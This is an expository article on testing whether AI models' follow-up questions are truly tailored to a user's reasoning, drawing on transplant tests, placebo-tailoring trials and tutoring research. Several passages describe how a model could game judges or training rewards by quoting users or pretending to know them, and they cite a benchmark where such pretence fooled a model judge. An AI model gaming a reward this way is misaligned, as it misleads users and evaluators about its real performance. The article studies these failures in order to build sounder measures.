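Weizenbaum thought users supplied most of the understanding themselves. If a psychiatrist responds to a story about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. It was very hard to convince some users that ELIZA wasn't human.

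As a stricter test of understanding, he also proposed checking whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what they hear. If a user says they aren't married and later mentions their wife, a listener who is following might infer that the user is widowed or divorced. ELIZA's script treats "wife" as a family word, so it might reply, "Tell me more about your family." Today's language models can easily make that inference, and they can also find the weak point in the argument about the cycle lane. But they may still ask a stock question with a quotation from the user in front.

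### One question, eleven tests

The table shows how the question "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" would probably do on each kind of test.

| Test | Does the question look tailored? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rating its specificity in its own conversation | Yes | It mentions something this user said |
| Moving it to a conversation with a different problem | Yes | The new user never said that accidents fell |
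| Moving it to a conversation with the same problem | No | The quotation is true of the new user too |
| Uptake classifier | Yes | Repeated words predict uptake nearly as well as the classifier does |
| Pointwise mutual information | Yes | The quotation is much more probable in this conversation than in others |
| The same score, after subtracting a summary that includes the quoted claim | Mostly no | The summary already makes the quotation probable |
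| Similarity across conversations, unmasked | Partly | Different quotations make the assistant's questions look varied |
| Similarity across conversations, masked | No | Every question becomes "You said [claim]; what assumptions are you making?" |
| Anchor coding | No | Coders ignore a quotation that the question doesn't use |
| Counterfactual edit, comparing the text | Yes | The assistant may quote the new sentence |
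| Counterfactual edit, counting what the question asks | No | It still asks about assumptions |

The tests that show such a question is a template all keep the quotation from counting as evidence of tailoring, either by moving the question to another conversation where the quotation is also true, hiding the quotation, having coders ignore it, or including it in the comparison.

However, a different quotation could pass some of these tests too. Suppose the assistant asks, "You think the lane caused the fall; what assumptions are you making?" This wouldn't fit the user who trusts the new kerb, because that user says one year proves little. It also wouldn't fit the user who only miscalculated the percentage. The stock question looks tailored even when compared against the nearest hosts, because it quotes the step that those hosts lack.

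It is debatable whether this question is still a template. Its ending is stock, but the assistant picked out the inference that most needs examining, and the user might reexamine it. One question can't show whether the choice was deliberate, but over many conversations the researcher can count how often the assistant quotes a part that is on the answer key of weak inferences. If each argument has four parts and one is on the key, quoting at random would succeed 25% of the time. A simple rule such as "quote the last thing the user said" might do better, so it is a fairer baseline. An assistant that clearly beats both is tailoring its choice of quotation, even if it always asks about assumptions.

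### Booklets and machines that only seemed personal

Health researchers have tested how people respond when material looks tailored but isn't, a design they call placebo tailoring. In one trial, 240 adult smokers received a standard booklet, a slightly personalized one or an extensively personalized one. The advice about smoking was identical in all three. The more personalized the booklet appeared, the better the smokers rated it. Readiness to quit showed only a trend in the same direction, and the effect depended on what the smokers expected of tailored material.

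Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, followed up this work with 205 smokers. Half received a standard booklet and half a highly personalized one with no real tailoring. Some also received a letter beforehand to raise their expectations of the booklet. This time, smokers given the personalized booklet rated it higher, processed it more thoroughly, were more ready to quit and made more progress towards quitting. The letter also improved ratings, processing and readiness. Apparent tailoring may therefore have real effects, although the evidence is less consistent for readiness than for ratings.

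A similar effect appeared in an experiment on pain. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) applied painful heat to volunteers' forearms and gave them a machine that supposedly reduced the pain but was actually a defunct electrical stimulator with flashing lights. All the volunteers took sham genetic and skin tests. The researchers told one group that they were adjusting the machine to the results, and told the other that the tests were to check eligibility. They first secretly lowered the heat whenever the machine was on, so that it would seem to work. They then kept the heat constant and compared pain ratings with the machine on and off.

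In the main study of 85 people, the machine reduced pain intensity by 5.8 points out of 100 in the "personalised" group and 1.4 points in the control group. The assistant who ran the pain task didn't know which group each volunteer was in, and the researchers excluded 12 people who brought up the placebo effect. The difference is modest, and pain ratings are subjective, but the machine did the same thing for both groups.

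These results are about health, not reasoning, but they suggest that a quotation could make people take a stock question more seriously. If so, surface tailoring might be useful to them. A trial should therefore give one group of users bare stock questions, another the same questions with quotations, and a third tailored questions. If the tailored questions don't improve users' arguments more than the quoted ones do, any advantage over bare stock questions may come from the appearance of tailoring.

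### A model that pretended to know the user

Model judges can also mistake the appearance of tailoring for actual tailoring. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) introduced a benchmark for whether a model adapts its writing style to a user, and first checked how well a model judge could recognise this. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 prompts normally, then again with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, though it had no information about any user in either case. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers, supposedly on a scale from 1 to 10.

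| What the judge rated | Ordinary answers | Answers that pretended to know the user |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |
| Personalization, with no information about the user | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalization, given a list of the user's traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalization, given a description of a person | 0.81 | 1.78 |

Without information about the user, the judge was almost completely fooled. Its personalization rating rose by 7 points while its quality rating fell, so it wasn't simply rewarding better writing. Information about the user made the judge much harder to fool, but the pretence still raised the rating. The paper's introduction gives only the comparison between 1.78 and 0.81, which understates how badly an uninformed judge can do. (The 0.81 is also below the bottom of the stated scale, so the judge must have given some scores of zero or the paper misdescribes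 the scale.)

Quality also affected the ratings. A much smaller version of the model scored 16% to 30% lower on personalization than the larger one, though neither knew anything about the user.

Judges of follow-up questions see the user's message, so they have more information than the uninformed judge. But they are checking for a vague quality, and a phrase like "given what you've told me about the accidents" may influence them in much the same way.

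### Randomized preferences

Spohn and colleagues address this by making users' preferences arbitrary, so that a model can't satisfy them by writing in a way that judges generally like. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their messages, such as enthusiasm. A hidden random mapping determines what kind of replies users with that trait want. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and unpersuasive ones in another. During training, a system can try out replies on simulated users and learn from their scores, but it never sees the mapping.

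In the paper's notation, a vector **a** lists the user's traits, with 1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 for a trait that plays no part. The matrix C is the random mapping, and the user's preferences are **p** = C**a**. If J_j(y) is the judge's score for how strongly reply y shows style j, the reward is

$$r = \sum_j p_j \, J_j(y) = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji} \, a_i \, J_j(y)$$

The proof that an unpersonalized model scores zero on average needs two conditions. Every entry of C must average zero over the random draws, and C must be independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the reply. Independence allows the average of each product to be split in two:

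$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}] \; \mathbb{E}[a_i \, J_j(y)] = 0$$

The judge's bias appears only in the right-hand average, which is always multiplied by zero. Suppose a judge gives all of a model's replies 8 for persuasiveness. The model's reward is 8 when the user wants persuasive replies and −8 when the user wants the opposite, so its average reward is zero. If the judge were stricter and gave every reply 3, the average would still be zero. A model that had learned what the user wanted might score 8 when the user wanted persuasive replies and 2 when the user wanted the opposite, for an average reward of (8 − 2) ÷ 2, or 3.

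Spohn and colleagues state the result for models that ignore the user's earlier messages, but the same argument applies to a model that constantly quotes them. If the model has no information about the mapping, its replies are independent of C and its average reward is zero, however often it quotes the user.

The zero is an average over random mappings, so a single run can be above or below it. In a simpler version of the check, a coin toss decided whether to reverse each style score. Answers that pretended to know the user averaged 5.42, close to the neutral midpoint of 5.5. In the full benchmark, with Qwen3.5-27B and 10 random mappings, an unpersonalized model won 1.04 comparisons for every loss against another unpersonalized set of replies. The best method, which predicted a style instruction from the user's earlier messages, won 1.79 for every loss. When the model was given the user's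 strongest preference directly, it won 2.88. So the measure can detect real adaptation, at least when a language model wrote the users' messages.

This remedy doesn't directly apply to follow-up questions. A user may reasonably prefer either persuasive or plain replies, but a researcher can't reverse the scoring so that missing an argument's weak point counts as success. The researcher can instead randomize which weak point the argument has.

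For the cycle lane, a coin toss could decide whether the user credits the lane without comparing other streets or miscalculates the percentage. A judge who can't see the conversation, and doesn't know how the coin landed, then rates how directly the assistant's question addresses each flaw. The score is the rating for the flaw that was present minus the rating for the other one. These ratings are invented:

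| Question | Score if the comparison is missing | Score if the percentage is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tailored question for each flaw | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| "What assumptions are you making?" | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 |

The judge rates the stock question as more relevant to missing comparisons than to arithmetic, but that bias cancels out. The effect of a quotation that is true in both versions also cancels out, but the effect of quoting the flaw itself may not. The judge might rate "You said that was a 58% fall; what assumptions are you making?" highly for addressing the percentage, although the question does little more than repeat it.

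### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers often train a model by having it generate several replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. The reward could be a transplant score, such as the percentage of judges who accept a question in its source minus the percentage who accept it in a host. This risks teaching the model to quote users instead of following their arguments.

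To see why, suppose that judges accept a stock question 90% of the time in its source, with or without a quotation. When the model tries to write a tailored question, it succeeds 70% of the time. Judges accept 95% of the successful questions in their sources, but only 40% of the failures, which misread the argument. The average for these attempts is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40, or 78.5%. With invented acceptance rates for the hosts, the rewards are as follows:

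| Strategy | Accepted in source | Accepted in far hosts | Reward with far hosts | Accepted in near hosts | Reward with near hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock question | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Stock question with a quotation | 90% | 5% | 85 | 90% | 0 |
| Attempt at a tailored question | 78.5% | 5% | 73.5 | 35% | 43.5 |

With far hosts, quoting the user gets more reward than trying to tailor the question, because a quotation is easy to get right. Tailoring would have to succeed about 91% of the time to get as much reward. With near hosts that share the quoted claim, quoting gets no reward, but training would then favour quoting whatever the hosts lack, such as "You think the lane caused the fall".

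The repetition penalty that Li and colleagues examined had a related weakness. It missed many reworded repeats, but that doesn't show that the model had learned to evade the penalty.

Spohn and colleagues' ratings suggest that training could easily produce a similar shortcut, since one instruction was enough to fool the uninformed judge. Adding quality to the reward wouldn't necessarily help, because which behaviour it encourages can depend on what the judge knows about the user. If quality and personalization counted equally, answers that falsely implied knowledge of the user would still score higher with the uninformed judge, by 15.35 to 9.96. Ordinary answers would score higher with a judge who had a description of the user (8.87 to 8.24) or a list of the user's traits (12.93 to 11.94).

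### Countermeasures and their limits

The most direct countermeasure is to include surface-tailored questions as controls. A short program can take a claim from each source conversation and put it in front of a stock question, much as ELIZA did. If acceptance falls as much for these controls as for the assistant's questions when both are moved to another conversation, the test can't distinguish surface tailoring from real tailoring. It also helps to make several versions, as in the smoking trial: the bare stock question, one that mentions cycle lanes, and one that quotes the user's claim. Any rise in ratings from one version to the next shows how much the judges reward the appearance of tailoring.

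Controls made by a simple program may be too clumsy for a fair test. "Why do you say your street is safer because accidents fell after the lane opened?" is grammatical, but few modern assistants would phrase it that way. A language model can write smoother controls, but it may pick out the weak inference without being asked to, which would make some controls partly tailored. Choosing the quoted claim at random before the model writes the question reduces that risk, and coders can check the results.

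Researchers can also replace the quotation with a neutral reference and repeat the test. "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; what assumptions are you making?" becomes "About what you said: what assumptions are you making?", which fits almost any conversation. "You said accidents fell after the lane opened; did they also fall on streets without a lane?" becomes "About what you said: did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?", which still fits only certain arguments. The change in score shows how much of the original score came from quoting.

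Replacing the quotation with "what you said" works only if the question makes sense without the quotation. "You said the street is safer; safer for whom?" is about the user's word "safer", and "About what you said: for whom?" is barely a question. A program that looks for exact quotations will also miss paraphrases such as "Given the drop you describe". The researcher should therefore have people mark the restated parts, make the same replacements in the human tutors' questions, and report both sets of results. If the replacement also makes many of the tutors' questions look templated, it removes too much.

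Quotations are less useful as clues when the host shares the source's vocabulary. If no suitable conversation exists, the researcher can add the quoted claim to a host, so that both users say accidents fell after the lane opened. The added sentence must not give the host's user the same flaw, and the sources need similar edits. Even then, the two conversations must differ somewhere, and the assistant can quote the difference.

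Finally, researchers can keep some tests out of training. If developers train a model with far hosts, for example, researchers can evaluate it with near hosts, anchor coding and counterfactual edits. A large rise in the training score without a rise in the other results would suggest that the model had learned to quote the user. Keeping the hosts secret or drawing new ones each time is not enough by itself, because quoting the user works against almost any far host. Randomization works in Spohn and colleagues' benchmark because no single style suits every mapping.

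A test that isn't part of training can still affect the final model if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each one's near-host d′ has a standard error of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.19 above that version's true value by luck. If the versions also differ in how much they quote the user, and quoting raises the score, developers will tend to choose the version that quotes most. Using fresh conversations for the final evaluation removes the advantage due to luck, but the advantage due to quoting remains unless the final test uses a measure that quoting can't improve.

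## When a general question is the right one, and how to read the results together

All these tests treat a portable question as suspect. That makes sense only if tailored questions help people more than general ones do, and there is less evidence for this than one might expect.

### Prompts to stop and think

In 2003, the education researcher Elizabeth Davis reported a study of 178 middle school students working on a complex science project. All of them got the same prompts for completing it. Some also got generic prompts, which only asked them to stop and think, while others got directed prompts, which hinted at what to think about. The students with generic prompts developed a more coherent understanding than those with directed prompts, who more often reflected unproductively. Students who reflected poorly did worse on the project.

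*Determining the effectiveness of prompts for self-regulated learning in problem-solving scenarios* (Ifenthaler, 2012) found much the same with 98 university students, randomly assigned to three groups. They read an article about the immune system and had to work out how an influenza infection differs from an HIV infection. After 15 minutes, the first group received a general request to "reflect critically on the course and outcome of your problem-solving process". The second received the same request with nine unfinished sentences to complete in their heads, such as "I could solve the problem better next time if I..." The third received no prompt. On a 13-question test, the first group improved by an average of 3.7 correct answers, and the other two by 1.7 each.

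This comparison was a little unfair to the directed prompts. According to the study's schedule, students had only ten minutes left when they received the prompts, and the directed group had nine sentences to get through. The generic prompt also told students to improve their diagram of the subject if necessary, while the directed prompt only implied this in its last sentence. The generic group may have learned more because they spent those minutes on the immune system.

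Ifenthaler, drawing on Davis, suggests that directed prompts give learners less autonomy and more to process because they introduce an expert's way of reflecting. Two chemistry and education instructors add another reason in Times Higher Education's *Questions that support reflection and sense-making in STEM education* (2026). A student who is asked "What is the purpose of adding acetic acid?" may understand the chemistry but not know what kind of answer the instructor expects.

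However, the researchers wrote their directed prompts in advance, without knowing what any particular student would think, so the prompts weren't tailored. An equivalent for the cycle lane would be "Think about whether the weather affected your figures", put to everyone who mentions accident figures, including the user who miscalculated the percentage and a user who had already allowed for the weather. These studies therefore compared broad templates with narrow ones. They show that a narrower question can be worse, but they don't test a question that depends on what the student said.

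The point about autonomy does apply to tailored questions. Asking "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" shows the user a weakness in the argument that they would have to find themselves if asked "What could make this conclusion wrong?"

### Questions that the learner completes

The educational psychologist Alison King built a teaching method on question stems that suit any subject, such as "What might be a counter-argument for ...?" and "What is the difference between ... and ... in terms of ...?" Students tailored these templates by filling in the gaps. King explains in *Scripting Collaborative Learning Processes* that students who write such questions have to identify the main ideas and work out how they relate to one another and to what they already know.

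*Improving lecture comprehension* (King, 1991) describes an experiment in which ninth graders learned to pose questions for themselves during lectures. Some then put their questions to one another, and others answered their own. Both groups understood the lectures better than students who discussed the material in small groups or reviewed it alone, and still did on a test ten days later. Neither comparison group received tailored questions, so the experiment can't show whether tailored or general questions work better. It does show that students can learn to question themselves, which is useful when no assistant is available.

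King also gave fifth graders a card of fixed questions for solving problems, such as "Do we need a different strategy?" Students who had trained with the card solved problems more successfully. The training also taught them to give fuller answers, so the questions may not account for all the improvement.

### Time, liking and learning

*I am confused! How to differentiate between…?* (Shahriar and Matsuda) is the closest published comparison of tailored and stock follow-up questions. Middle school students taught algebra to a simulated pupil, which asked them to justify their steps. For one group, a system called ExpectAdapt chose the follow-up questions by having the language model GPT-3.5 write an ideal explanation, compare it with the student's, and ask about something missing. In a sample exchange that the researchers gave the model, a student says that dividing is a good step, "but not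 right now". The pupil then asks how this equation differs from an earlier one in its number of variable terms, which the student had left out. Another group got only static requests to explain more, and a third got no follow-ups.

Students averaged 21.4 seconds per problem answering questions with ExpectAdapt, compared with 8.9 seconds with static follow-ups. But the two groups did equally well on the final test after adjustment for their starting scores (p = 0.88). Shahriar and Matsuda argue that the adaptive questions were more efficient because those students taught an average of only 27 problems, while the others taught 61. However, the two groups spent a similar amount of time with the software overall, at 204 and 242 minutes.

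The study is also too small to show which kind of question is better. Only nine students used ExpectAdapt. The researchers recruited them separately and compared them with 33 students from an earlier study. With groups of nine and 17, the margin of error on the difference in learning is roughly 0.85 standard deviations, so either kind of question could be much better than the other.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared ways of responding to learners' mistakes in a much larger experiment, in which 400 adults practised writing equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, participants received the correct answer, a generic explanation, a generic explanation with a personalized account of their error, or a chat with a Socratic tutor built on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

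The tutor's questions were tailored to different degrees. In a sample chat about a yard with a 10-foot gate, it first asked for the perimeter without a gate, a question that would suit almost anyone stuck on the problem. The participant answered correctly but then removed a whole side of the yard to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation.

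Participants corrected 64% of their errors in these chats. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practised problems (p = 0.048), but no higher on questions that went beyond what they had practised. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit from the chats. The personalized explanations did not measurably improve learning compared with the generic ones.

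The experiment is stronger evidence for Socratic tutoring than for tailoring. The tutor gave participants several more attempts at each problem, and their sessions took nearly twice as long. A tutor that responded to every error with "Which part of the problem does your equation leave out?" would also have given them extra attempts. Without a comparison group taught that way, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from fitting the questions to the error.

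People are also lukewarm about personalized replies. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had five models answer prompts with and without relevant facts about a user, such as the user's profession or preferred format. Human judges rated 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones. Replies from the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly better than neutral, and personalization made replies from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse. The judges were not the users, and a person's profession is different from a step in their argument. The results are therefore evidence against assuming that any use of personal details improves a reply, but not against asking about someone's reasoning.

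The models also tended to use details that people considered irrelevant. Human judges said that about 20% of the facts about a user should affect a given reply, while the models treated 40% to 60% as relevant. One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. An assistant instructed to tailor every question might similarly use an unimportant detail, such as the colour of the cycle lane.

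The table separates three outcomes that people often run together.

| Comparison | Time | Liking | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive or static follow-ups (Shahriar and Matsuda) | More time answering per problem | Not reported | No clear difference |
| Socratic tutoring or explanations (Asher and colleagues) | Nearly twice as long | More interesting, less frustrating | Better on practised skills only |
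| Personalized or generic explanations (Asher and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Personalized or generic replies (Zhang and colleagues) | Not measured | Marginal benefit at best | Not measured |
| Generic or directed prompts (Ifenthaler) | Same schedule | Not reported | Better with generic prompts |

Time is the hardest of these to interpret. A user who takes a minute to answer may be thinking hard, or may not understand the question. Liking can also mislead, as with the smokers who preferred booklets that only looked personal. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, participants who got explanations or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more effective than those who saw only the correct answer, but they did not reliably learn more. A trial of follow-up questions should therefore measure whether users' later arguments improve,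 including arguments they make without the assistant.

### When to ask a general question

Ifenthaler distinguishes learners who lack a skill from those who have it but don't think to use it. A general prompt may be enough for the second group, but the first needs more guidance. If the user with the cycle lane knows about before-and-after comparisons, "What else could explain the fall?" may be all they need. If they reply that nothing else could, that suggests they need more guidance, and the assistant can ask about other streets.

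A general question also makes sense when the user hasn't given much reasoning. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools, where only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When a message has neither, an assistant that tailors its question anyway has to guess what the student is thinking. It would learn more by asking "How did you get that?" The programming tutors in *MUSE* likewise tended to support students' own methods better after opening with a stock question about the student's approach.

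A question can also fall between general and tailored. An article by instructors in Times Higher Education recommends questions that are open but tied to the subject, such as asking students to describe how they currently understand equilibrium and then say whether the day's results fit. The instructors use these questions early, and directed questions later to consolidate what students know. This advice comes from teaching experience rather than a trial, but the order makes sense for an assistant too, because it lets users show what they can do before the assistant points out a flaw.

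### What each pattern of results suggests

A question that would fit other conversations may still be a good one, so a researcher has to read the transplant test together with the other tests. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results and a way to check it.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Portable, and the assistant asks it everywhere | A template | Generate the question repeatedly in one conversation, and see whether human tutors also ask something general at that point |
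| Portable, but anchored to a step in the reasoning | Both users made the same error | Move the question to a near host whose user did not make that error |
| Portable, but the assistant stops asking it after a counterfactual edit | A stock question that the assistant chose for this argument | Edit other steps, and check whether the choice follows the answer key |
| Not portable, but unchanged by a counterfactual edit | Surface tailoring, or a question about some other part of the argument | Replace any quotation with "what you said", then edit the step that the question is actually about |
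| Not portable, and responsive to the edit | Tailored to the user's reasoning | Compare with a paraphrase and an irrelevant added sentence, then test whether the question helps |

If a question is portable only because both users made the same error, the host conversation was poorly chosen, and the result doesn't show that the question is templated.

### An invented assistant with 100 questions

Suppose a researcher takes one question from each of 100 conversations with an assistant. Judges accept 90% of the questions in their source conversations and 53% in near hosts. Each question has too few judgements to classify on its own, so the researcher groups the questions by the kind of thing they ask and follows up each group.

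| Group | Questions | Accepted in near hosts | Follow-up result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare stock questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?" | 35 | 88% | Repeated samples from one conversation are no more alike than questions from different conversations |
| Questions about a missing comparison | 15 | 67% | Ten of the 15 hosts lack a comparison too; in hosts that include one, acceptance is 20% |
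| Stock questions with a quotation | 20 | 30% | With "what you said" in place of the quotation, acceptance is 85% |
| Other questions about a step in the reasoning | 30 | 20% | After an edit to that step, the share of samples that ask the question falls from 60% to 10%; an irrelevant sentence lowers it only to 55% |

With the transplant alone, the researcher would have misjudged two groups of questions. The questions about missing comparisons looked fairly portable because most hosts had the same flaw. The stock questions with quotations looked tailored because they quoted something the hosts lacked. Correcting both groups raises overall acceptance in near hosts only from 53% to 57%, because the two errors nearly cancel out. The total can therefore stay almost the same even when many questions switch between templated and tailored. Here, 55 of the 100 questions are templated and 45 are tailored.

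The 35 bare stock questions still need a closer look. Suppose 15 of them followed only a sentence of reasoning from the user, and human tutors also asked something general in 12 of those 15 conversations. The assistant's general questions there are mostly reasonable. The other 20 followed a full argument, and tutors asked something general in only three of those conversations, so most of the assistant's general questions there are missed opportunities.

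### Setting a threshold from human tutors

A target of no portable questions would discourage the assistant from asking how a user reached a conclusion, even when it can't tell. It would also penalize good questions whenever two users make the same mistake, and reward the assistant for quoting users unnecessarily. The target isn't achievable either, because judges make mistakes. If careless judges accept 5% of questions that don't fit, even a perfectly tailored set will appear 5% portable.

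Human tutors provide a more realistic target. The researcher has several tutors each write a question for all 100 conversations, then puts their questions through the same transplant, with the same hosts, number of judgements and corrections. For instance, ten tutors might have the following rates of acceptance in near hosts: 22%, 25%, 28%, 30%, 31%, 33%, 35%, 38%, 42% and 46%. The average is 33% and the standard deviation is 7.5 percentage points. The range that should contain another such tutor 95% of the time is

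$$\bar{x} \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} = 33 \pm 2.26 \times 7.5 \times \sqrt{1.1} \approx 33 \pm 18$$

Here x̄ is the average, s is the standard deviation, n is the number of tutors, and t comes from a standard table for samples of ten. The range runs from about 15% to 51%, so the assistant's 57% is unusually high. An assistant at 5% would fall below the range and be asking far fewer portable questions than any of the tutors, so the researcher should check whether it is quoting users or asking about minor details.

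When a tutor asks a general question, they can note why it seemed right, and a second tutor can say whether they agree. For the control items in the transplant, the researcher kept only questions whose anchor a second tutor could identify. Filtering the tutors' questions that way here would remove the general ones and push the threshold towards zero.

Ordinary tutoring is also not necessarily good tutoring. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) examined 52 stretches of dialogue in which tutors guided students through a topic in a science text, and judged 81% of them shallow. Tutors mostly asked students to recall a definition or slightly extend what they had just said. The paper also describes an earlier case in which a tutor ignored a physics student's confusion on five of six occasions. If the threshold were based on tutors like these, an assistant could pass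 just by matching them. Recruiting experienced tutors and giving them time to reread each conversation would be better, though even their average shows only what skilled people do, not what helps users most.

In a second study, Chi and colleagues had the tutors prompt students instead of giving explanations or feedback, and the students learned just as effectively. A tutor may therefore help by getting a student to do more of the thinking, even without a tailored explanation. If a trial found that users improved as much with general questions as with tailored ones, there would be little reason to hold the assistant to the tutors' rate.

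Where tailoring does matter, it helps to set separate thresholds for different points in a conversation. With a single threshold, the invented assistant could get below 51% by dropping the general questions it asks when users have said very little, even though tutors would ask them too. With separate thresholds for those early moments and for fully stated arguments, the developer would see that the assistant needs to change what it asks after a user has set out their reasoning.
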